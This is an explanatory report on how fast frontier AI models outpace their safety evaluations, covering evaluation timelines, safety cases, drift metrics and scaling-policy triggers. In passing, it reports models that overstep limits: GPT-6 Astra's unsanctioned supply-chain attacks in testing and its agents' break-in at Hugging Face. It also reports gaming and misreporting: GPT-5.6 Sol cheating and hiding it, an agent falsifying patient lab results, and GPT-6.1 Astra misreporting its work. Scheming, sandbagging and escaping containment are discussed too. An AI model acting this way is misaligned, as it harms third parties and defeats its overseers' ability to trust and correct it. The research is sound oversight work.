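| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Final checkpoint, before release | 26 Jun 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 | 13 days before |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | – | 23 Jul 2026 | 16 Jul 2026 | 7 days after |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Before release | 28 Sep 2026 | 3 Sep 2026 | 25 days after |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | – | 22 Sep 2026 | 22 Sep 2026 | Same day |

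METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the model's public release. However, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, the same day METR published, so the report had no lead if release is counted from when the first customers got access.

AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the model's launch, but OpenAI's system card had already described AISI's findings on launch day. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* also discusses them. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people build on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's own test of unauthorized actions had rated Astra much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers who looked only at that result would have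 missed an important disagreement.

METR published its reports on o3 and GPT-5 on their release days too. Since GPT-4.5, five of its seven reports made in partnership with developers have appeared on release day and one on the first day of a preview. That is faster than in 2024, when METR reported on GPT-4o 86 days after its release. But the matching dates also suggest that the launch date determines when the evaluation ends. Nothing in the table suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic would have waited if the testers had needed another month.

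Access before release makes a large difference. METR evaluated DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement and published on 5 March 2025, 44 days after DeepSeek released the model. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 in only a week, but they called their assessment preliminary and it covered only cyber capabilities.

The table also leaves out models that nobody assessed in this way, so an evaluator can finish every assessment on time and still miss most of the models. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and METR's list has no evaluation report on any of them. METR did estimate time horizons for other models in those months, including Claude Opus 4.6, but a full report also covers how a model reasons, what the developer has disclosed and what the results imply for particular risks.

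### What fits into two weeks

METR kept a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model OpenAI released in November 2025. The evaluation took about two weeks, but METR had much less time with a version it could rely on.

1. On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint, and on 7 November another one.
2. On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical of METR's questions about how it had trained and used the model.
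3. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
4. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its evaluations again.
5. On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report, and on 19 November it published the final one.

METR collected its results after the bug notice, except those it attributes to the early checkpoint. The main results therefore date from the last seven days at most, and METR had a draft ready two days after the notice.

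The short schedule limited the report's secondary checks. METR tried two other harnesses, including OpenAI's own Codex, to see whether its usual one was holding the model back. Both seemed to do worse, but METR could not complete a comparison on exactly the same tasks in time. It also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint to look for faulty tasks, and found seven. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Finally, METR searched 81 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. It found none, but called the sample very limited and hoped to analyze the reasoning in all its main runs in future.

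METR saved time by relying on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified independently. OpenAI said, for example, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

METR also kept the question narrow. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to lead to two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can copy itself and survive without human support. So it had to decide only whether the new model was such an improvement. It did not assess the model's alignment, persuasive abilities or usefulness for building weapons. It also left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it had examined for GPT-5, because a convincing answer might need much deeper collaboration with OpenAI. Two weeks were enough to answer METR's question,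 but a reader could easily mistake the answer for a general finding that the model was safe.

The time between finishing an evaluation and publishing it also matters. Under METR's confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had the same arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions after either review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat such a report as formal oversight.

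More time would probably change some results, because an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing the evaluator allows, as AISI found. Evaluators can save some time with optstop, a tool AISI released that keeps running a test where the estimate is still uncertain and stops once it is precise enough.

### Assessing the next models in advance

An evaluator can also try to make one assessment cover several releases. METR did this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by estimating how capable OpenAI's models could become over the following six months.

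1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible time horizons for the model and plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models.
2. In each sample, it moved the starting date back 60 days, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally.
3. It projected each sample forward and, for every future date, took the value that only 2.5% of the samples exceeded.

The worst-case result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered even 20 hours too low for either of the two dangers it assessed, so it concluded that further development on trend would carry little risk from them for six months. OpenAI released four leading models in that period, if GPT-5.3-Codex counts as one. METR's conclusion was meant to cover all of them without a new test, unless a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing broke the trend.

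The projection's accuracy is hard to judge. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on a revised set of tasks, the estimate was either below the worst case for April or far above it, depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated. An advance assessment of this kind still needs a later measurement to confirm it, and by June the method of measurement had become unreliable.

METR has begun to assess developers as well as individual models, with one exercise in February and March 2026 and another from August to October. These assessments take much longer than a model evaluation. During the second, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. But METR proposes that the assessments examine how a company handles internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm unnoticed, and how much AI is accelerating its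 research. The answers to these questions need not change with every release. Some of the work can also be reused. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot of this approach.

Sol misbehaved quite openly, by cheating and concealing what it had done, and METR took some comfort from OpenAI having detected and shared this. If a later model misbehaves less, it may be better aligned, or it may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks testing before release cannot answer this important question, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a few more weeks with the finished model would not provide.

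### A laboratory trial

Some dangers can be measured properly only by watching people use a model. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial of whether AI help makes novices better at laboratory biology. The results appeared in February 2026. Participants with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the whole series of tasks, which was the trial's main measure.

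By then, newer models had become the strongest. In August, while the trial was still running, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, and GPT-5.2 came out in December. GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in the month of publication.

A finding of no clear benefit loses the most value when it is delayed. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, their more capable successors would probably have helped too, unless stricter safeguards prevented it. A finding of no clear benefit is much weaker evidence about those successors. The trial is still useful because it measures what people could do with mid-2025 models, and it can test whether high scores on biology benchmarks translate into success in the laboratory. Researchers could publish sooner,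 but they can do little to shorten the laboratory work.

### How old published evidence is

The laboratory trial's delay was not unusual. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 empirical studies that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026, and counted the days from the release of each study's newest model to the study's publication.

| Type of publication | Number | Median age of newest model |
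|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| All | 40 | 281 days |

OpenAI or Anthropic would normally replace a leading model about four times in 281 days. The journal figure is longer than the year Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.1. At least half of the journal articles therefore described models more than a year old, and readers may be unable to repeat some of the tests.

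Papers published quickly could still rely on old models. The newest models in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old. Another paper appeared three days after its acceptance, but its newest model was already about 287 days old, so slow editing after acceptance does not explain the model's age.

Of the 40 studies, 35 included a model whose developer had released a successor by the publication date. Only three clearly repeated part of the work on a successor, and only seven gave a dated snapshot or an equally precise identifier for a model. Most readers therefore could not tell whether a study's conclusion still held for the newer model, or exactly which version of the older model had been tested.

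Iacono chose the studies to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types, so the figures do not estimate how old AI research is in general. He selected and coded all the studies himself, with no second person checking his decisions, and used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to find candidates and help with calculations. Every study included an OpenAI model, and most covered subjects such as medicine, education and coding rather than safety. Iacono measured age from the newest model in each study, even if the researchers had done most of their work on an older one, which makes the evidence look more recent than it is. He also describes a much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, covering more than 18,000 studies, which measured the gap in capability instead of days and found a substantial one.

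Iacono suggests running a small set of cases on the successor instead of repeating every study after each release. The set would be chosen in advance and include difficult questions, important failures and results near a decision threshold. This could take days rather than the months the original study took. But nobody has yet shown that such a sample reliably predicts the result of a full repeat, and Iacono lists this as a question for further research.

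### How much of a model's service an assessment covers

A simple calculation puts these delays on the same scale. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the sources. Suppose a developer freezes a model, releases it *P* days later and keeps it in service for *L* days. If an assessment takes *A* days from the freeze, the share of the service period that remains when it finishes is

coverage = 1 − (*A* − *P*)/*L*,

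with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1.

*L* can be either the time until a successor arrives or the time until retirement. The time until a successor averages 66 days across twelve intervals between consecutive models in three groups, which are OpenAI's leading general models, Opus models and Fable models. Anthropic currently plans to wait at least a year before retiring a model. The table uses both 30 days and 12 days for *P*. The 12 days is the time from METR's receipt of the final GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint to the model's release.

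| Length of assessment | Until successor, *P* = 30 | Until successor, *P* = 12 | Until retirement, *P* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 60 days | 55% | 27% | 92% |
| 180 days | 0% | 0% | 59% |

A three-week assessment can finish before release or soon after it. A two-month assessment misses much of the time when the model is the newest, and one longer than 96 days misses all of it, even if it starts 30 days before release. A six-month assessment still has some value for the many customers who keep using an older model until it is retired.

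*A* − *P* is the delay after release, so the formula also works for real reports whose freeze date is unknown. AISI's report on Claude Opus 4.5 covered 97% of the time until the next Opus, its report on GPT-5.5 covered 91% of the time until GPT-5.6 Sol, and its report on GPT-6 Astra covered 67% of the time until GPT-6.2 Astra. Iacono's median preprint, published 56 days after its newest model, would cover 15% of a 66-day period and 85% of a year, while his median journal article would cover none of either period.

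The formula gives an assessment no value until it is complete, although a developer can act on early findings, as OpenAI could with METR's draft. It also assumes that the model and its safeguards stay the same throughout the service period. Release is the wrong starting point for some dangers because, as METR points out, AI could speed up dangerous research or escape human control while a developer is still using it internally. An assessment that finishes on release day covers 100% of the public service period but may come too late for those risks.

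Late results can also help in assessing newer open-weight models. AISI reported that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A six-month study of a closed model's cyber abilities might therefore appear just as a comparable model becomes available for anyone to download. The study's findings about safeguards would not apply to the open-weight model, because anyone running it themselves can leave out the developer's filters.

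### Release dates that moved

Developers choose *P*, which the calculation treats as fixed. If an assessment takes 60 days and the developer waits 60 days instead of 30, coverage of the period before the successor's release rises from 55% to 100%. Several decisions in 2026 show that developers sometimes wait.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in preview for 13 days. It describes the testing before general release as its most extensive evaluation period yet, combining human attackers with large-scale automated tests. Google also took 13 days to move Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon from restricted to general access. With Argon, it may have wanted to give cybersecurity defenders a head start as well as allow more time for testing. A preview helps outside evaluators only if they get access to the model and can publish before the general release.

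OpenAI imposed stricter conditions on GPT-6 Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI then concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. It also required Astra-based models to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them, and restricted their use for an initial period. For the public launch, OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities more tightly than to the rest of the model.

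Even with these precautions, OpenAI had not finished assessing Astra on launch day. On 9 September it expanded the system card's explanation of the limits of its alignment tests. On 22 September it added results from updated alignment evaluations and corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had misconfigured. Readers in the first week saw a less complete and partly incorrect version of the card.

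GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest evidence that test results can override a release date. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal safety tests. This is stronger evidence than a preview because customers never got the model. But OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests. It knew about AISI's findings on unsanctioned attacks before it launched GPT-6 Astra, but judged that the model's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

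Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also kept assessments of GPT-6 Astra current for longer. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra on 15 October, for example, AISI's report would have covered 40% of the time until GPT-6 Astra's successor instead of 67%.

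## Theory: when a safety argument survives a change to the model

A six-month assessment of a leading model normally finishes after the developer has replaced that model. Its conclusion may still hold for the successor, because a safety case depends on a limited number of assumptions about the tested system. A change to the model matters only if it makes one of those assumptions false.

Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear power and aviation, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) found it largely unclear what one for a frontier model would look like. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. Developers already rely on two of them, arguing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe or that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one.

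### An inability case and a safeguard case

Take the danger that a model helps an amateur break into a company's computer network. In an inability case, the developer tests the model on simulated networks, sees it fail, and concludes that it could not give an amateur much help. That conclusion assumes that:

- the served model is no more capable than the tested checkpoint;
- the simulated networks are no harder to attack than real ones, so a model that fails in the test would also fail in practice;
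- the testers drew out as much ability as attackers will while the model is in service;
- the model did not deliberately underperform.

In a safeguard case, the developer concedes that the model could carry out the attack and argues that classifiers, refusals and account checks would stop an amateur from using it that way. This assumes that:

- everyone reaches the model through the safeguards, so nobody has stolen the weights and every host applies the same filters;
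- the testers attacked the safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers will;
- the developer fixes a new jailbreak before many people have used it;
- the requests that slip through do no more harm than the developer allowed for.

The table applies some of the changes from earlier sections to both cases.

| Change | Inability case | Safeguard case |
|---|---|---|
| More capable successor, same safeguards | Fails unless new tests show that the successor is also unable | May survive, but each request that slips through could do more harm, and the model's own refusals need new tests |
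| Better harness for the same model | Fails if the harness draws out the missing ability | May survive, with more harm from each failure |
| Weaker classifier or different routing | Survives | Fails until someone tests the new arrangement |
| New jailbreak | Survives if testers used a version without safeguards | Fails until the developer fixes it |
| Stolen weights | Survives unless the thieves can train in the missing ability | Fails |
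| Host without the developer's filters | Survives | Fails for that host's customers |

Inability cases and safeguard cases are vulnerable to almost opposite changes. An inability case can survive nearly any edit to the serving layer, but a better model or harness may overturn it, so fast releases are the main threat. A safeguard case may carry over to a successor model, but one engineer can invalidate it in an afternoon by changing a filter. The main threat to safeguard cases is therefore unannounced changes to served systems.

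A developer may also have to switch from one kind of case to the other. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a successor is the first to reach that level, it needs a different argument, which rerunning the old tests cannot supply. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, so the argument has to be ready before there is a finished model to test.

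An assumption can also fail before anyone notices that the argument depends on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured, because a model that persists for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Those evaluations had depended on the implicit assumption that behavior in short tasks was a good guide to behavior in long ones. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole task histories before restoring limited access.

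### Dynamic safety cases

Developers could catch more of these failures if they wrote the assumptions down and had software check them. Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, borrowing two methods from work on self-driving vehicles. Checkable safety arguments link claims to evidence in a form that software can read, and safety performance indicators measure whether a claim still holds in use.

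1. The developer writes the safety case as a tree. The main claim, such as "this model does not significantly help with cyberattacks", branches into smaller claims, and each branch ends in evidence such as a test result.
2. The developer links each claim to its evidence and to the part of the system it concerns. Software can then check, for example, whether a test result belongs to the current version.
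3. The developer attaches indicators to the claims and gives each one a threshold.
4. When a linked item changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software flags the claim, along with the claims above it that depend on it.
5. Staff follow rules set in advance to decide whether to gather new evidence, add a safeguard, narrow the claim or withdraw the model. They then revise the tree.

If Anthropic had linked a claim about Claude Fable 5 to the settings of its safeguards, the software would have flagged that claim on the day of the 11 June change, whereas a yearly review would have missed it for months. But the software can check only what someone has put in the tree. In 2025, Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The software would have flagged this only if the tree had included a claim about routing or an indicator sensitive enough to detect the fault.

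The choice of links also determines how many false alarms staff receive. A claim linked to OpenAI's system_fingerprint label for the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o would have needed review about twice a day. Indicators cause false alarms too, because test results vary by chance. If a developer checks 20 indicators every week and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing has changed, staff will investigate about one false alarm a week. Stricter thresholds would reduce that number but miss more real changes.

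Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a template for a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities. This shows that a developer can express such an argument in checkable form. They did not take a live frontier model through a series of real updates, so it does not show that the method works on one. Nobody has measured how many dangerous changes the software would catch, or whether staff could revise the argument before the next release. Constant updating will not add a route to disaster that the tree left out, and the researchers stress that the original argument has to be right, particularly where the possible harm is severe.

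OpenAI has adopted one element of this approach, an automatic measurement tied to a required response. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary has probably been breached, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Staff can stop a dangerous run under these rules, but they would still have to work out which safety claims the incident had undermined.

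### Measuring drift between versions

Someone who wants to carry a safety argument over to a new version needs to know how much the model's behavior has changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest giving both versions the same fixed set of requests and counting those on which the outcome differs. If *g*(*x*) is the type of outcome that a version produces for request *x*, such as answering, declining or referring the request to a person, the drift between the old and new versions is

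*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)].

A high *D* does not mean the new version is worse, because it may now refuse requests it should have refused before. Abbas and colleagues use the measure to find the requests that need inspection. Their paper is conceptual, so they have not tested how well this works.

A low *D* does justify one useful conclusion. Let *r* be the share of requests in the set that lead to a harmful outcome. A request can raise or lower *r* only if its outcome changes, so

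|*r*_new − *r*_old| ≤ *D*,

provided that the outcome types separate harmful replies from harmless ones. If *D* is 1%, the harmful share on that set has moved by at most one percentage point. The reverse does not hold. If 5% of requests switch from refusal to compliance and another 5% switch the other way, the refusal rate stays the same although *D* is 10%.

*D* can be small even when a change is serious. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test requests concern biological weapons, and the new version answers all ten where the old one refused. *D* is only 1%. A tester should therefore calculate *D* separately for each kind of danger, with enough requests in each group. If no outcomes change, the true rate of change on similar requests could still plausibly be as high as 0.6% with 500 requests, and well over 20% with ten.

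Abbas and colleagues also point out that the measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. Two versions may both answer a question about network security, one vaguely and the other with a working attack. A low *D* therefore adds almost nothing to an inability case, which depends on how good the answers are. It is more useful in a safeguard case, but only for attacks like those in the test set.

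Random variation raises *D* as well, so testers need the same-day repeat described earlier to tell how much of the drift is noise.

### How far successors differ

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests how behavior changes between models in the same family. It now includes models from 2026, and it puts AI agents in 40 workplace scenarios where they can reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 eligible ones. An agent running on the model MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the 25 others.

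Each model faced every scenario twice, once with an order to reach the target and once with only an incentive to do so. Four AI judges scored the runs. The table gives the share of runs in which each model intentionally broke a rule.

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
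| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance variation. The scenarios are artificial, no human checked the judges' scores, and some pairs skip intermediate models. Even so, the GPT result is a strong reason not to assume that a safety conclusion about one model holds for a later one. Applying GPT-5.1's figure to GPT-5.5, released about five months later, would have understated GPT-5.5's misconduct in these scenarios by a factor of more than three.

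*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found more continuity in a study of 21 open-weight models. Refusal and compliance varied less within a family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the share of harmless prompts refused rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% on one benchmark, and the share of toxic prompts that led to harmful replies stayed below 0.12%. The difference between families was not statistically significant, because each family had few generations. The models are older and smaller than today's frontier models, and the researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether the pattern will continue.

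The two studies do not contradict each other. Al Hasan and Biswas sent single prompts, many of them about social groups, while Li and colleagues observed agents working under pressure over many steps. A developer could keep refusals steady from one model generation to the next while the models' behavior as agents changes considerably.

Refusals do not always stay steady between model generations, though. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 adversarial prompts to two generations of four model families. The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than against GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against Claude Sonnet 3.5. The paper reports an eight-point rise for GPT, but the success rates it lists imply a rise of about 21 points, so only the direction of the change is usable.

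OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less aligned than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was meant to replace, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it more often pressed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI found this decline by testing the new model, and would have missed it by relying on GPT-6 Astra's alignment results, which were less than a month old.

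### How long a margin lasts

An inability case can cover future models if the current one is far enough below the dangerous level. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the sources. Let *h* be the length of task that the current model can do, *H* the length at which it would become dangerous, and *d* the time in which successors double *h*. The margin, measured in doublings, is *m* = log₂(*H*/*h*), and successors reach the dangerous level after

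*T* = *m* × *d*.

Suppose the current model can do 12-hour tasks and the danger begins at 48 hours. The margin is two doublings, so if the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, successors reach the dangerous level in about eight months.

| Assumption | Doublings left | Doubling time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Progress is faster | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
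| Progress is slower | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| The model can do tasks twice as long as measured | 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| The danger begins at half the assumed length, and progress is faster | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| The model can do tasks four times as long as measured | 0 | 4 months | None |

An error in the doubling time changes *T* in proportion, so it matters most when the margin is wide. An error by a factor of two in either task length shortens or lengthens *T* by one doubling time whatever the margin, and when the margin is narrow, that can be all of *T*. METR's revisions show that errors of this size are realistic. The January 2026 change to GPT-5's time horizon was 0.6 doublings, or two and a half months in this example. The GPT-5.6 Sol estimate that counts cheating as failure and the one that leaves cheating out are 2.7 doublings apart, which is more than the example's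 whole margin.

At the average interval of 66 days, three successors would be released within the eight months, and a fourth about three weeks after that period ends. But the developer cannot safely wait the full eight months. If it runs new models internally for two months before release, one of them could reach the dangerous level after six months. If new safeguards take three months to build and test, the developer has to start on them three months after the original assessment, when only one successor would have been released.

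The formula also assumes steady progress, but a single release could use up the entire margin. A developer can guard against this by briefly testing whether each successor is still on the expected trend. METR combined a projection with such a condition when it tried to cover six months of OpenAI's models in advance. A safeguard case has no comparable timetable, because nobody can predict from past trends when someone will find the next jailbreak.

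### Whether developers will finish such cases

In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that if companies soon build AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work, they are unlikely to produce "high-assurance" safety cases for it. Such a safety case is a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI poses almost no existential risk, for example less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of an adequate safety case below 20% if a company built such AI within four years.

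His argument has several steps.

1. The company would have to protect the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Greenblatt thought no AI company was likely to manage this within four years.
2. It would also have to show that the model is not scheming, meaning that it does not pretend to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Even if all the evidence looked favorable, he might lower his estimate of scheming only to about 3%. The company would then have to reduce the risk by another factor of twelve.
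3. Monitoring and restrictions could supply part of that reduction. But he saw perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.
4. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research. On optimistic assumptions they would add the equivalent of six years' work, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases of their own.
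5. Closing the remaining gap could take a pause of many years. Greenblatt expected competition to prevent this, and he thought that a relatively responsible company often should not pause, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others.

The probabilities are Greenblatt's personal estimates, and the four years have not yet passed. His conclusion does not apply to a case like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, which does not claim that the risk is negligible. He thought cases with a looser limit, such as 5%, were more viable, though *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes his view that their effects on companies' behavior are real but "relatively small".

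Rapid releases make his standard harder to meet. Greenblatt notes that a safety case would probably cover one system for a limited time, so a company would have to keep the total risk from all its cases within the limit. A company that released a leading model every 66 days would release about 22 in four years. If each carried a separate risk, the limit for a single model would be about 0.011%, or one in 9,000. The limit would be less strict if the models shared the same risks, but then one mistaken assumption could undermine many of the cases at once.

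A developer may not have to start again with each model, because it can reuse the parts of a safety argument that concern security, monitoring and classifiers. Anthropic did this when it applied safeguard results from an earlier checkpoint to the final version of Opus 5. Good security would protect every later model too. But a developer cannot reuse security it has not yet achieved, and evidence about scheming has to come from each model itself. OpenAI could not reuse GPT-6 Astra's alignment results for GPT-6.1 Astra, though it could keep the same monitoring.

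Another reply is that one safety case can cover a range of models. This works for models well below a dangerous level, but Greenblatt's argument concerns models above it. A range also needs a reliable upper limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants to base shared capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore pass the limit through better reasoning while perplexity alone still placed it within the covered range.

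Developers can also wait until the safety case is ready, and sometimes did in 2026. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

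A safety case for training cannot rest on tests of one checkpoint, because training keeps changing the weights. OpenAI's guidelines therefore combine alignment training with containment and monitoring. The guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live alert that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They do not cover internal or public deployment. Containment can survive many changes to the weights, but only until a model can break out. OpenAI tries to keep containment ahead of its models' abilities by having its strongest models attack the system, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

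In that November post, OpenAI also says that it has introduced safety cases as a process, requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and releases models more slowly as a result. This is more than Greenblatt found in January 2025, when he saw no framework in which a company clearly committed to high-assurance cases. But OpenAI's test is whether its combined protections are "sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, which is looser than a 0.25% limit.

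The delays so far are also much shorter than the years Greenblatt had in mind. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but its next leading release still came within the usual interval. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. These examples show that companies can wait for weeks, which may be enough to finish an ordinary evaluation or repair a safeguard, but they are little evidence that a company would wait for years.

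OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is close to Greenblatt's explanation of why companies would not wait. OpenAI proposes a shared standard under which every company would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross a set capability level. That could remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, but InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

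## Rules: which changes call for a new evaluation

A shared safety standard like the one OpenAI proposes would have to define which changes require a developer to re-evaluate a model. Existing rules base this requirement on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, a measured gain in capability, or the type of change. Most of these rules concern new or more capable models. If a developer changes a safety classifier but not the model's weights, few rules clearly require a new evaluation, and some require only a report months later.

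### Anthropic's triggers, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

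Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risky subjects, by an amount equivalent to at least four times as much effective compute. This measure treats better training methods as if they were extra computing power.
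- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic used the calendar because it had no way to measure the effect of those improvements directly.

The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order an assessment. Otherwise the model needed no further testing under the policy.

Because Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed one, several small releases could add up to a trigger. Suppose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in a later version of the policy. It then grows fourfold in

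ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years,

or about seven and a half months. At that rate the six-month limit would come first. With a new Opus model every 60 days, Anthropic could have released about three of them between comprehensive assessments, although it also published a system card for each.

Anthropic replaced this scheme in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Under the July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its publicly deployed models, along with any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, but two events require a separate analysis between reports:

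1. Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed.
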